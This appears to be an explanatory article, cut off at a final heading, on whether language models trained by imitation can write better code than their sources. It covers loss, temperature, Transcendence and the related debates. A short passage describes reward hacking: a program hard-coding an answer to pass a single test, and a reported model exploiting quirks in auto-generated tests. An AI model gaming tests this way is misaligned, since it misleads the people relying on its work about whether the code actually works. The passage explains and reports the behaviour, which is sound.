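# Whether a model trained to imitate code can write better code than it was trained on

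## What is training by imitation, and what would count as improving on the data?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Developers train one by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts a very large collection of existing writing well. For most current models, that collection includes a great deal of source code, most of it written by people. The trained model can then write new text, including programs, by drawing one piece after another from the probabilities it has learned. Whether it can program better than those people depends on how the training works and on what "better" means, since the word covers at least five different claims about code.

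### Predicting the next token

The pieces of text are tokens: words, fragments of words, or symbols. Take the task of adding up the whole numbers from 1 to N. A program can do it with a loop that adds 1, then 2, then 3, and so on up to N. It can also use the closed formula N(N+1)/2, which a programmer might write in Python as

`total = n*(n+1)//2`

The pair of programs comes from *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* (Shypula, Madaan and colleagues, 2023), which collects slower and faster versions of the same code. A model might read the line above as eleven tokens: `total`, `=`, `n`, `*`, `(`, `n`, `+`, `1`, `)`, `//` and `2`.

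In next-token prediction the model receives the tokens up to some point and gives a probability to every token that could follow. Training then nudges the parameters so that the token that really does follow becomes more probable. The cross-entropy loss measures how far off the model is:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ assigns. Suppose the model assigns `+` a probability of 0.8 after `total = n*(n`. The next token in the data is `+`, so that position adds −ln 0.8, or about 0.22, to the loss. If the probability were 0.15, it would add 1.90. The loss for the line is the sum over all eleven positions, which equals the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the whole line.

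Developers still watch this number closely. According to *AI #197*, an issue of thezvi's newsletter, OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed it as a measure of progress in the field. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and a base model is a model before the later training under discussion.

What does the loss push the model towards? Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, write it as a sum of two parts:

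$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\mathcal{D}} \,\|\, p_\theta) + H(p_{\mathcal{D}})$$

The first part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the data, and it is zero only when they match. The second part, the entropy of the data, depends on how varied the data is and not on the model's parameters. So the target of training is to reproduce the data's mixture of good and bad programs.

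Suppose ten programmers have solved the sum task, seven with the loop and three with the formula. The average loss on that choice is lowest, at 0.61, when the model gives the loop a probability of 0.7 and the formula 0.3. A model that gave the formula 0.9 would write faster code, but its loss would be higher, at 1.64, because the equation doesn't include running time.

Imitation training, in the broad sense used here, means training a model to reproduce given outputs. A source is any person or program whose outputs are in the training data.

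### From probabilities to programs

To write a program, the model draws a token from its probabilities, appends it, and repeats. A setting called temperature, usually written τ, reshapes the probabilities before each draw:

$$p_i^{(\tau)} = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the model samples from the probabilities it learned. If a single token decides between the loop and the formula, their probabilities stay at 0.7 and 0.3. At a temperature of 0.5 they become 0.84 and 0.16, and near zero the model writes the loop almost every time. Low temperature amplifies whatever is most common, which in this case is the slower program. This helps when most sources are right and their mistakes differ. Users of the newest products cannot always rely on the temperature setting. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) notes that Anthropic tells programmers to omit it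 for Claude Fable 5.2.

After the first round of training, developers usually continue with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on expected outputs. Each example pairs a request with an answer, and the loss is the same cross-entropy, now counted only over the answer. Huang and colleagues point out that if the answers come from another model, that model's distribution becomes the target. Supervised fine-tuning is still imitation and has the same weakness, which *CodeForge-MA* (2026) describes as rewarding code that looks like the reference rather than code that runs.

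The training objective can strongly favor a model whose usual program is broken over one that almost always writes a correct program. Suppose the formula line is the reference. One model gives a probability of 0.9 to each of ten tokens in the line but only 0.1 to the plus sign, because it nearly always writes a minus there. Its loss is about 3.4, and its usual program returns 45 for the numbers 1 to 10, when the answer is 55. A second model writes a correct loop almost every time and gives the formula line a probability of one in a thousand, so its loss is about 6.9.

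In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own programs instead of imitating reference answers. A procedure scores each program, and further training makes higher-scoring programs more probable.

For code, the score usually comes from a verifier, a procedure that evaluates a program using no information about who or what wrote it. Verifiers include timers, proof checkers and unit tests (small checks that run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers).

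### Five senses of "better than the data"

The table runs from the weakest claim to the strongest.

| Sense | Claim | What one has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The program is not in the data | A search of the training data for the same text |
| 2 | It beats the average source | Correctness, and a score such as speed, averaged over the sources |
| 3 | It beats the best single source over a range of tasks | The model's average score and each source's, on the same tasks |
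| 4 | It beats the best solution in the data for one task | Correctness, and the score of every solution to that task in the data |
| 5 | It beats every solution known to anyone | Correctness for all inputs, the best published result and, if one exists, a mathematical bound |

Code can easily be new without being better. Renaming `total` to `running_sum_7` probably produces a new line, but the algorithm is the same. Changing a 2 to a 3 may produce a line that is new but wrong. Long copies are rare because there are so many possible strings. Even if a writer had only two sensible choices at each token, there would be about 10³⁰ strings of 100 tokens, and any collection of text contains at most a tiny fraction of them.

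In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) searched the Pile, a public collection of 334 billion tokens, for strings written by Pythia-12B, a model trained on exactly that collection. They found that 93% of the model's ten-token strings and 99% of its 100-token strings appeared nowhere in the data. For human text written after the Pile was collected, the figures were 98% and 100%. The model copied more at lower temperatures, and at 0.5 only 71% of its ten-token strings were new. Many of the copied strings were software licences and boilerplate code. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) had already reported a similar result for smaller models, whose strings of more than six words were almost always new. These findings don't show that the models wrote better than their sources.

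The other four senses need a score, and before the score they need correctness. That is less simple than it sounds, even for a one-line sum. In C++ with ordinary 32-bit integers, the formula multiplies before it halves, and from N = 46,341 the product no longer fits. The loop keeps giving the right answer up to N = 65,535. A test suite that stops at N = 1,000 would pass both programs and crown the formula, which on a stretch of larger inputs is the worse program. (Python's integers grow as needed, so the line above is safe.)

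Shypula and colleagues measure improvements in speed by the speedup, which is the old running time divided by the new one. Counting operations leads to the same conclusion without timing the code. For N = 1,000,000, the loop performs a million additions, while the formula performs one addition, one multiplication and one division. The ten programmers average about 700,000 operations, so a model that always writes the formula does far better than their average. It does this by reproducing what three of the ten already wrote, and its code is no faster than theirs.

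Beating the best single source becomes possible when there are several tasks. Imagine one programmer who knows the formula but sorts lists slowly, and another who sorts well but writes the loop. A model that takes the formula from the one and the sorting from the other outscores both, without a single program that its data lacked. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, gave this kind of improvement its name and a definition:

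$$R_{p_{\text{test}}}(\hat{f}) > \max_{i} R_{p_{\text{test}}}(f_i)$$

The left side is the average reward of the learned model $\hat{f}$ over a chosen distribution of test inputs, and the right side is the average reward of the best of the sources $f_1, \dots, f_k$. The comparison depends a good deal on the choice of test inputs. If every test were the sum task, the first programmer would already earn the highest possible reward, and the model could only tie. The comparison also requires knowing how good each source is. Zhang and colleagues work with chess, where players have ratings, but code collected from the web has no such ratings.

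For sense 4, suppose instead that all ten programmers wrote loops. A model that produced the formula would then beat every program in its data. But its output might not be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything the training data makes likely. Training collections also contain mathematics pages, so the model could have translated a known formula into code rather than found the solution itself. Showing that the output is out-of-distribution therefore requires searching the training data for the idea as well as the code, which is hard to do well in a collection of trillions of tokens.

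The formula can never qualify in sense 5, because mathematicians have known it for centuries. It also leaves little room for improvement, since it takes three operations whatever the size of N, as long as the numbers fit in the machine. A claim in sense 5 has to be checked against published work rather than the training data, and it often needs a proof, because tests cover only the inputs somebody chose. The proof for the sum is short. The formula is right for N = 1, and adding N+1 to N(N+1)/2 gives (N+1)(N+2)/2, which is the formula for the next number. Researchers use a different kind of proof, called a lower bound, to see how much improvement is still possible. It shows that any program for the task needs at least a certain number of steps.

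The table lists the senses in order of difficulty, but satisfying a later one does not guarantee satisfying the earlier ones. For example, a system that sets one world record and fails at everything else satisfies sense 5 but not sense 3.

### Three ingredients

The systems behind the best-known results combine imitation with two other things, and each of the three does something different to the sum task.

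Imitation supplies the raw ability. At a temperature of 1, the model in the running example writes the formula three times in ten.

Selection by a verifier discards a model's worse attempts without changing the model. Best-of-k means drawing k programs and keeping the one that the verifier scores highest. With eight draws and a timer as the verifier, the chance of getting the formula rises from 30% to 94% (1 − 0.7⁸). A related measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests. Evolutionary search repeats selection over many rounds. In each round, a model rewrites earlier programs, a verifier scores the results, and the better ones become starting points for the next round.

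Further training on scores does change the model. Huang and colleagues show that it differs from imitation because the target depends on the model itself. With pass-or-fail rewards, the target is the model's own distribution restricted to the programs that pass. Their theorem implies that an ideal update multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded programs by the same factor. If unit tests give the loop and the formula the same reward, their ratio therefore stays at seven to three however many wrong programs are eliminated. To change the ratio, the score has to include speed. Self-play, in which the model supplies its own opponents, problems or examples, also counts as this kind of training when its results are used to update the model.

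Scores create a risk of reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the intended task. If the only test is N = 10, a program that always prints 55 gets full marks. *CodeForge-MA* reports a similar problem, in which a model learned to write very short programs that exploited odd cases in automatically generated tests.

Current models combine these methods so thoroughly that they are hard to separate. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) gives an unusually full account for a coding model. Training began with a general base model and continued with next-token prediction on trillions of tokens, about 600 billion of them from whole code repositories. The data also included records of a larger Qwen model working through programming tasks, with failed attempts removed. For fine-tuning, the team used a separate program to test proposed code and discarded what did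 not work. For reinforcement learning, it used unit tests as the reward. The imitation stages therefore also relied on a verifier, which filtered some of the examples the model learned to imitate.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning as "the standard paradigm", which it applies after pre-training on 45 trillion tokens. It attributes essentially all the gains from this later training to better tasks and environments, many of them with automatic checks. The coding specialist in the company's earlier report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), was also fine-tuned first and then trained with reinforcement learning.

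OpenAI discloses less about its September 2026 flagship, GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirms that OpenAI's reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, and the launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits a combination of pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment work. The *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including source code, along with synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Some of the training data therefore came from other models that had themselves been through reinforcement learning.

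When a model like this writes an excellent program, the program alone is no evidence about what imitation can do. A cleaner test scores the base model on single attempts, with no selection. DeepSeek-AI reports that its base model solves 79.4% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems with unit tests, with one attempt at each. That score measures the effect of imitation only to the extent that the training data is free of code that a verifier had already selected.

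## Does predicting the next token limit a model to the quality of its authors?

The argument for a limit is that next-token prediction pushes a model to write each program as often as its sources do. Its average result should therefore match the average of its sources, and the best source should do better. *Transcendence* (Zhang et al.) proves a version of this as Proposition 1. The proof is sound, but it applies to an idealized model, and researchers disagree about how much a real model can learn from prediction.

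### Why a perfect imitator cannot beat its best source

Suppose there are $k$ sources, and source $i$ answers task $x$ with program $y$ with probability $f_i(y \mid x)$. To build the training data, someone draws a task, picks one of the sources at random and records its program. A model with the lowest possible loss matches the frequencies in the data, which here are the average of the sources:

$$\hat{f}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

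A model's expected reward on a task is the reward of each possible program multiplied by the probability of writing it, added up over all programs. This sum is linear in the probabilities, so averaging the sources' probabilities also averages their rewards. The same holds after averaging over the test tasks:

$$R(\hat{f}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(f_i)$$

An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, and it equals that number only if all the sources score the same.

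If three authors solve a task 60, 50 and 40 percent of the time, a model that imitates each of them in a third of its programs solves it 50 percent of the time. That matches the middle author and is ten points below the best. If the training data also includes a fourth author who succeeds 10 percent of the time, and the model imitates all four equally often, its success rate drops to 40 percent.

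Writing one token at a time makes no difference, because a model that matches the training data's probabilities for every next token also matches its probabilities for whole programs.

Having authors with different strengths doesn't help either. If Ann solves 90 percent of summing tasks and 10 percent of sorting tasks, and Ben does the reverse, the imitator solves half of each kind. All three then solve 50 percent of an even mix of tasks.

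### Where real code departs from the proof

That last result depends on Ann and Ben being equally likely to answer every task. In practice, people mostly publish code for problems they understand. If Ann writes 90 percent of the summing programs in the data and Ben 90 percent of the sorting programs, the imitator solves 82 percent of each kind (0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 10). Ann and Ben each still average 50 percent, so the model beats both of them at a temperature of 1, without selection or further training. Zhang and colleagues mention this possibility, which they call Bayesian weighting, but leave the analysis to later work.

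The proof also assumes unlimited data, a model that can fit any pattern, and training data that covers every possible input. Zhang and colleagues note that their chess experiments don't meet the last condition, since most positions after about move 15 are new. A request for an unusual program is also new, so the training data contains no frequencies for the model to match, and its output depends on how it generalizes from similar tasks.

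A model that generalizes imperfectly can easily fall below the average of its authors. One commenter on *GPTs are not Imitators, nor Simulators, but Predictors* (2023), an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, gives an argument that he attributes to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Each token a model writes may take it slightly further from the text it learned from, and it then predicts the next token as if a person had written its mistakes. If every token carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of an error that ruins the program, only 61 percent of 500-token programs will avoid such an error. Another commenter replied that a writer can notice and fix an error, which would stop errors from compounding.

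Finally, the proof assumes that we sample from the model's unchanged probabilities. Lowering the temperature changes them, and Zhang and colleagues show that doing so can make a model outperform its best source.

### When prediction is harder than writing

A year before that proof appeared, the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had attacked the idea of a limit from another side. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. (GPT is OpenAI's name for its language models, and the essay is the same one that appeared on LessWrong.)

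His simplest example is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves. An author can write "2021, 43, 47" by picking two primes and multiplying them. A model that reads from left to right gets 2021 first and has to factor it to predict the 43. If it instead assigns equal probability to all 21 two-digit primes, this prediction adds ln 21, or about 3.04, to its loss. If it can factor, the prediction adds almost nothing. Training to reduce the loss therefore favors factoring, even though no author of the list factored anything.

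Yudkowsky gives a second example with hashes, which are scrambled codes that a computer can calculate quickly from a text but cannot practically reverse. If a page lists each hash before its text, predicting the text means reversing the hash. He also mentions the results sections of scientific papers, where the authors wrote down what an experiment showed. A more everyday example is a programming tutorial that prints a program followed by its output. The model has to work out that output, which the author usually got by running the program.

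Yudkowsky applies the same argument to human mistakes. A person needs no special insight to make an error, but an observer who can predict which error they will make must know them very well. He compares this observer to an actress who accurately plays a clumsy character without being clumsy herself.

He concludes from these examples that a GPT's task is harder than being a human, which he calls "naked mathematical truth." The researcher Jan Kulveit disputed this in a reply posted under the essay the next day. Kulveit agreed that next-token prediction does not stop at human level, but he objected to the comparison. Human brains also try to predict what they will see and hear, and with no bounds on accuracy that task is as open-ended as predicting the internet. In his view, people and GPTs differ instead in the data they receive, how they are built and how much computation they have.

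Kulveit also warned against inferring a system's abilities from its training objective. Some people try to predict lottery numbers, but the difficulty of that task is no evidence of their skill. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a similar point with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which each player first sees the opponent's move in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but a player who wins a third of the time, the rate expected from guessing, hasn't learned to break it.

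If one token in a billion depends on factoring, learning to factor lowers the average loss by about three billionths, so a model with limited capacity lowers its loss far more by learning to indent correctly.

Yudkowsky answered that he had been replying to a narrower claim, that a model trained on human text has no reason to learn anything the people who wrote that text could not do. His examples refute that claim, and Kulveit's reply does not undermine them. They show that better prediction continues to lower the loss beyond the level of human ability, though they don't establish that any actual model exceeds that level.

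### A perfect predictor of buggy code writes bugs

Even if a model learned more than its authors knew, it might not write better programs than they did. To achieve low loss, it must be able to predict what an author will write, including the mistakes, and ordinary sampling then reproduces what it predicts.

Return to the formula for adding the numbers from 1 to N. Imagine that half of all files come from careful authors, who type a minus for the plus 1 percent of the time, and half from careless authors, who do so 50 percent of the time. With no other information, the chance of the slip is 25.5 percent. Now suppose that an earlier function in the same file contains a slip of this kind. The chance that the author is careless rises from 50 to 98 percent, and a perfect predictor writes the wrong sign 49 percent of the time. A cruder model that ignores the rest of the file stays at 25.5 percent.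 Its loss is higher, and in this file its code is better. (Later experiments have put buggy code in front of real models to see whether they continue in the same vein.)

Across all files, the two models make the mistake equally often, but only the better predictor has learned to distinguish careful authors from careless ones. A user may be able to use this by changing the prompt. Tom Shlomi, another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, noticed that texts often give an outcome before the events that led to it. If a collection of chess games names the winner before the moves, a user can type that White wins and let a good enough predictor supply moves that fit.

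For code, the heading could be "This solution passed all tests." Suppose it appears above every passing program by the three authors and above no other programs. After this heading, a perfect predictor writes a correct program every time, while the best author succeeds only 60 percent of the time. Proposition 1 still holds formally, because every author's programs under that heading are also correct, but only the predictor can produce a correct program on demand. To do so, the model must have learned which programs pass on tasks it has never seen, which is most of what it needs to know to write them.

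A commenter called titotal was not persuaded. He argued that a model trained on human games would use its computation to model how a champion plays, and that Stockfish, a chess engine designed only to win, would easily beat it. He conceded that a future GPT might beat the best human player by matching patterns in winning games, but argued that a system built to win would play much better with the same computation.

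Christiano asked whether a model does its most useful reasoning in order to predict what a person would write, or reaches good answers by predicting a person's reasoning step by step to the person's conclusion. Measuring the loss cannot answer this. He suggested a comparison, which for code could mean asking a model for a program's output directly and then asking it to write out how a programmer would trace the program by hand. If the trace gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying people's steps. Christiano expected copied steps to matter most for economically useful work until models became far stronger.

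### Sutskever, Sutton and Silver

In 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, whether next-token prediction could only match human performance. "I challenge the claim that next-token prediction cannot surpass human performance," Sutskever replied. He suggested asking the model what a person with great insight and ability would do, even if no such person exists. He argued that predicting text well means understanding the thoughts and habits that produced it, and that a model with this understanding could work out how someone with a better mind would act. He expected this to work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree."

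Proposition 1 doesn't show whether Sutskever is right, because the person he imagines isn't in the data. The data does contain ordinary people's attempts to portray brilliant programmers, in novels for instance, and a perfect predictor might just reproduce those. His proposal works only if the model can generalize by continuing the trend from weak programmers to strong ones and beyond. In November 2025, he and Patel discussed why humans generalize better than models.

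Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a Turing Award winner, takes nearly the opposite view. In *Richard Sutton*, his 2025 conversation with Patel, he said that language models learn what a person did in a situation, while intelligence comes from acting and seeing what happens. He doesn't consider next-token prediction to be predicting the world, because the token is the model's own action, not the world's response to it. He added that without a goal, a model has no standard for judging whether an output is right or wrong.

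Patel countered that imitation gives a model reasonable first attempts, which training on results can improve, and pointed to systems that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton rejected this view in general but treated mathematics as different, because a system can have the goal of finding a proof. Programming looks more like mathematics than like the physical world. When a task has good tests, they provide the standard that Sutton finds missing, though such a standard is harder to find for a request like "make this easier to maintain."

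In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton and his former student David Silver, who worked on the Go program AlphaGo, grant that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but doubt that imitation alone can surpass people in many important fields. Crouse (2025), in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, reports that they see the knowledge available from human data as close to running out in coding, mathematics and science. Such a shortage would matter even if Proposition 1 were false.

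Both have since founded companies on this view. Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026, and Fortune (2026) described him as one of the most dogmatic proponents of reinforcement learning, which he held was the only route to AI that surpasses human knowledge. His new laboratory, Ineffable Intelligence, plans a system that learns entirely from its own actions. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin write, "No pre-training. No imitation." The announcement is good evidence of what Silver intends, but Huang and Lin's firm, Sequoia, is an investor, so it is poor evidence that the plan will work.

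Sutton's position in 2026 is milder than his reputation suggests. In Sequoia's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he called language models both a success and a warning. He said they used enormous computation to absorb the internet, and then the internet's finite size began to hold them back. He also said that prior knowledge and learning need not conflict in principle. Javed, the cofounder of Sutton's company Oak Lab, went further and accepted as much pre-training as anyone wants, but he objected that the models stop learning once people start using them.

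The two were harsher about synthetic data, meaning training examples that a program generates. Sutton called it "a big mistake," and Javed said that people currently decide which examples are good, so human expertise remains the bottleneck. This objection is weaker for code, because unit tests can sort generated programs without an expert reading each one, though someone still has to choose the tasks and make sure the tests are right.

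### Which disagreements are about words

Part of the disagreement is over the word "imitation." Yudkowsky contrasts prediction with the training of generative adversarial networks, in which a model only has to produce examples that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Such a model could make up a plausible text and its matching hash without ever having to recover a text from a hash. Christiano replied that most people who talk about imitation probably mean next-token models. Here, "imitation training" includes next-token prediction, whatever happens inside the model, and Yudkowsky's examples are compatible with that usage.

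A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* complained that its title makes a claim about what GPTs are, while its argument concerns only the task they train on. The Astral Codex Ten post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* separates what a system is trained to do from how it thinks. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing arithmetic is thinking about numbers. Likewise, researchers at Anthropic found that their model Claude predicts line breaks by rotating and comparing curved shapes in a six-dimensional space, which looks nothing like looking up word frequencies in a table. Sutton and Patel similarly disagreed about whether predicting the next token counts as having a goal, but settling that dispute would not change what any model can program.

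Other disagreements are factual. Sutskever's claim about the imagined expert is true or false of a given model, and someone could test it on one trained only to predict human text. The same reviewer remarked that the question was already academic by 2024, because developers were adding so many other kinds of training. The answer is still interesting, but the added training makes the test harder to run on the best current systems.

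Whether imitation helps or hinders later learning from results is also a question of fact. Sutton argues against imitation on historical grounds, saying that researchers who began with human knowledge became attached to it and were overtaken by methods that relied on computation and experience. For code, Patel's side has a strong practical argument. If an imitator writes a correct program once in a thousand attempts, it has a 63 percent chance of at least one success to learn from in a thousand attempts. A learner that guesses blindly has almost no chance of hitting one particular program of 100 tokens, given the roughly 10³⁰ possible strings counted earlier. It could start learning only if many different programs were correct, or if it earned some reward for partial progress.

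## How can a model that only imitates outperform everyone it imitates?

The proof that an imitator cannot beat its best source holds only if outputs are sampled from the model's unchanged probabilities, every author is equally likely to answer every task, and the test tasks also occur in the training data. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes what becomes possible when each condition fails. Lowering the temperature can remove mistakes that differ from author to author, which the paper calls skill denoising. If authors write mostly about what they know, the model can draw on the right author for each task (skill selection). If a task is new to all the authors, the model may still be able to combine what they knew separately (skill generalization).

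### Removing scattered mistakes

Suppose that at some point in a program, 40 percent of the programmers a model imitates write the right token and the rest make different mistakes, so the model gives the right token a probability of 0.4 and each of six wrong tokens 0.1. Ordinary sampling is then right 40 percent of the time, as the programmers were. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, so the right token now has 0.16 out of 0.22, or about 73 percent. At a temperature near zero, the model writes the right token almost every time.

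If the authors share a mistake, the right token might still have a probability of 0.4, while one wrong token has 0.5 and another has 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5, the model is right 38 percent of the time, down from 40 percent at a temperature of 1, and near zero it is almost never right. A low temperature strengthens whatever the authors agree on, including their errors.

Zhang and colleagues compare sampling at a temperature near zero to a majority vote among the people a model imitates. They prove that some low temperature beats the best of those people if and only if always taking the most probable answer does. The outcome therefore depends on how often the most common answer is right. If it is right on seven tasks out of ten, the model scores 70 percent, which beats a group whose members each score 60 percent but not a group with one member who scores 80 percent.

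A model that always picks the most probable answer can outperform a programmer even if it was trained only on that programmer's work. If the programmer knows every answer but types something random 30 percent of the time, the model will do better. The same method can work when almost nobody knows the answer. Suppose ten authors each know a different topic and guess at random among 100 possible answers on everything else. For any question on those topics, the right answer gets 10.9 percent of the probability and each wrong one gets 0.9 percent, so the most probable answer is always right.

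Abreu and colleagues tested this with invented facts that the model could not have seen before. They built a network of about 54,500 facts about fictional people, places and works. They created simulated experts by replacing a set share of each expert's facts with false ones, and generated paragraphs from each expert's version of the facts. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, on these paragraphs. With 100 experts who each had 20 percent of the facts right, the model answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly at a temperature of zero, but its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts at a temperature of 1.

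### The chess experiment

In that experiment the errors were random by design. Human errors are messier, and Zhang and colleagues studied the ones chess players make. Using games from Lichess, a free chess site that rates its players, they trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in the written record of a game. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and another up to 1500. The training data didn't include the board, the rules or the players' ratings. To rate the models, the researchers had each one play 300 games against three levels of the chess engine Stockfish. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

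The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached around 1500 at a temperature of 0.001, though elsewhere the paper puts the weaker of the two at about 1450. They outperformed the players they were trained on only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts.

To see where the improvement came from, the researchers compared each move in 100 games by the 1000 model with 100 moves that the same model would have made at a temperature of 1. The lower temperature raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6 to 29.6 percent. It raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably and then make one terrible move, and that different players make different mistakes of this kind.

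A single error can similarly break a program. If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of introducing a fatal error, 61 percent of 500-token programs would have none. If a lower temperature halved that chance, the share would rise to 78 percent.

The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not play better than those players. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its data was not diverse enough. They think a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, which a vote removes. But 1500-rated players tend to share the weaknesses that separate them from 2000-rated players, so a vote would not remove those. In support, the researchers found that players' moves in common positions varied less as the rating limit rose. They could measure this only in positions with more than 100 recorded moves, which leaves out most of the middle of the game.

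Another possible explanation is that a model of this size that isn't shown the board stops improving near 1500 whatever games it learns from. All the models had 50 million parameters, so the experiment can't separate this explanation from a lack of diversity.

### Drawing on whoever knows the topic

Selection doesn't need a low temperature. The model that imitated Ann and Ben beat them both, by 82 percent to 50, because each wrote mostly about the problem they were better at. Abreu and colleagues prove that a model trained on two authors, $a$ and $b$, can beat both of them at a temperature of 1 only if

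$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{test}}}\big[(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

Here $r_x(f_a)$ is author $a$'s average score on task $x$, and $g(a \mid x)$ is the share of the examples of that task that $a$ wrote. On the whole, the author who is better at a task must also write more about it. For Ann and Ben the left side is (0.9 − 0.1) × (0.9 − 0.1), or 0.64. If they had written equally often about everything, the left side would be zero and the model could not have beaten both.

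The model can outperform every author only if different authors are best at different problems, and the inequality can hold even when one author is best at all of them. Suppose Ann is right 90 percent of the time on both problems, Ben is right 10 percent of the time on both, and Ann writes 90 percent of everything. The left side is still 0.64 and the model still scores 82 percent, but Ann now scores 90 percent.

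Even then, the model's advantage is over a range of tasks, which is sense 3 of the table. On Ann's own problem, the original Ann is right 90 percent of the time and the model 82 percent. This kind of improvement gives no reason to expect a better solution to any one task than the best in the data.

Unlike voting, selection can work even when most people share a misconception, as long as the people who hold it rarely write about the subject. In their second experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided their invented facts into 5,000 areas, gave each expert correct knowledge of only 1 or 10 percent of the facts, and varied how strictly the experts kept to what they knew. With enough experts who kept to their own areas, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect.

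Keeping quiet matters so much because false versions of a fact can otherwise far outnumber true ones. At the strictest setting, an expert who knows nothing about an area never writes about it. At the loosest setting tested, the same expert writes down false versions of one in five of the facts it comes across there. If only one expert in 100 knows a particular fact, the data will then contain about 20 false versions for every true one. The false versions in this experiment seem to have been random substitutions, as before, so denoising probably contributed to the result.

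For code, the condition is plausible for specialized libraries, since most people who call them use them for work. It's less plausible for introductory exercises, where beginners publish many solutions and experienced programmers have little reason to publish any.

### Combining what no single author knew

Denoising and selection both require someone in the data to have known the answer. Abreu and colleagues also asked questions that none of their experts could have answered, such as which award the screenwriter of *Glyndor Aetheralis* had received. Answering that requires knowing who wrote the work and what that person won, and the researchers chose test questions where different experts knew the two facts.

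This experiment used a larger model, the one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2. It trained on 6 million paragraphs of single facts, plus 80,000 two-step sentences whose two facts came from the same expert. On two-step questions that required facts from different experts, it was right 34 percent of the time. Always guessing the most common answer of the right type would have scored about 20 percent. So the model did combine knowledge from different experts, but it failed on most questions even though it could recall nearly all the single facts.

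The researchers argue that this should work in theory because learning favors the simplest rule that fits the data. A model can memorize every two-step answer separately, or it can store the single facts and learn to chain them. Chaining becomes simpler once two-step examples outnumber single facts by enough to offset the added complexity of learning to chain. The experiment had 80,000 two-step examples and about 54,500 single facts, so an ideal learner might well have chained them. The real model did so only some of the time, though its accuracy rose steadily as the number of two-step examples increased. Rewriting the single facts in more varied language raised accuracy to 37 percent.

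A much bigger gain came from letting the model write down the intermediate answer. When it named the screenwriter before the award, it was right more than 60 percent of the time. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns generalization into selection, because some expert knew the answer to each step. Code may benefit in the same way, since programs usually store intermediate results in named variables and programmers can write each part as a separate function.

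*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) gives a small example using Karel, a teaching language in which programs move a robot around a grid. A generator wrote 500,000 random programs of six to ten instructions and ran each on five grids. A model with 350 million parameters then learned to predict text that showed the grids before and after each program ran, followed by the program. The generator only had to run programs forwards, but the model had to work backwards from the results to a program, as with Yudkowsky's list of primes.

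With five possible instructions, there are about 12 million programs of these lengths, so the training data contained at most 4 percent of them. On 10,000 new sets of grids, the model wrote a program that worked on all five grids 92.4 percent of the time. Some of the test sets came from programs shorter than any in the training data. The researchers could partly read the robot's position and direction from the model's internal state as it wrote, which suggests it tracked what the program did.

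This doesn't meet the formal definition of transcendence, because every program in the data was correct for the grids above it. The source therefore scores 100 percent, and the model scores less. But the result shows that next-token prediction alone can produce a skill never used by the program that generated the data. The programs in the data had no loops or conditions.

None of these mechanisms involves inventing a new method. Abreu and colleagues say that their framework leaves out "skill discovery," and Zhang and colleagues warn that denoising is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. A model might recover the formula for adding up the numbers from 1 to N even if the authors it imitates often mistype it, or it might use the formula in a larger program that no one had written. If all those authors knew only how to add the numbers in a loop, the model could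 reach the formula through these mechanisms only by assembling it from other things they knew.

### Shared habits in code

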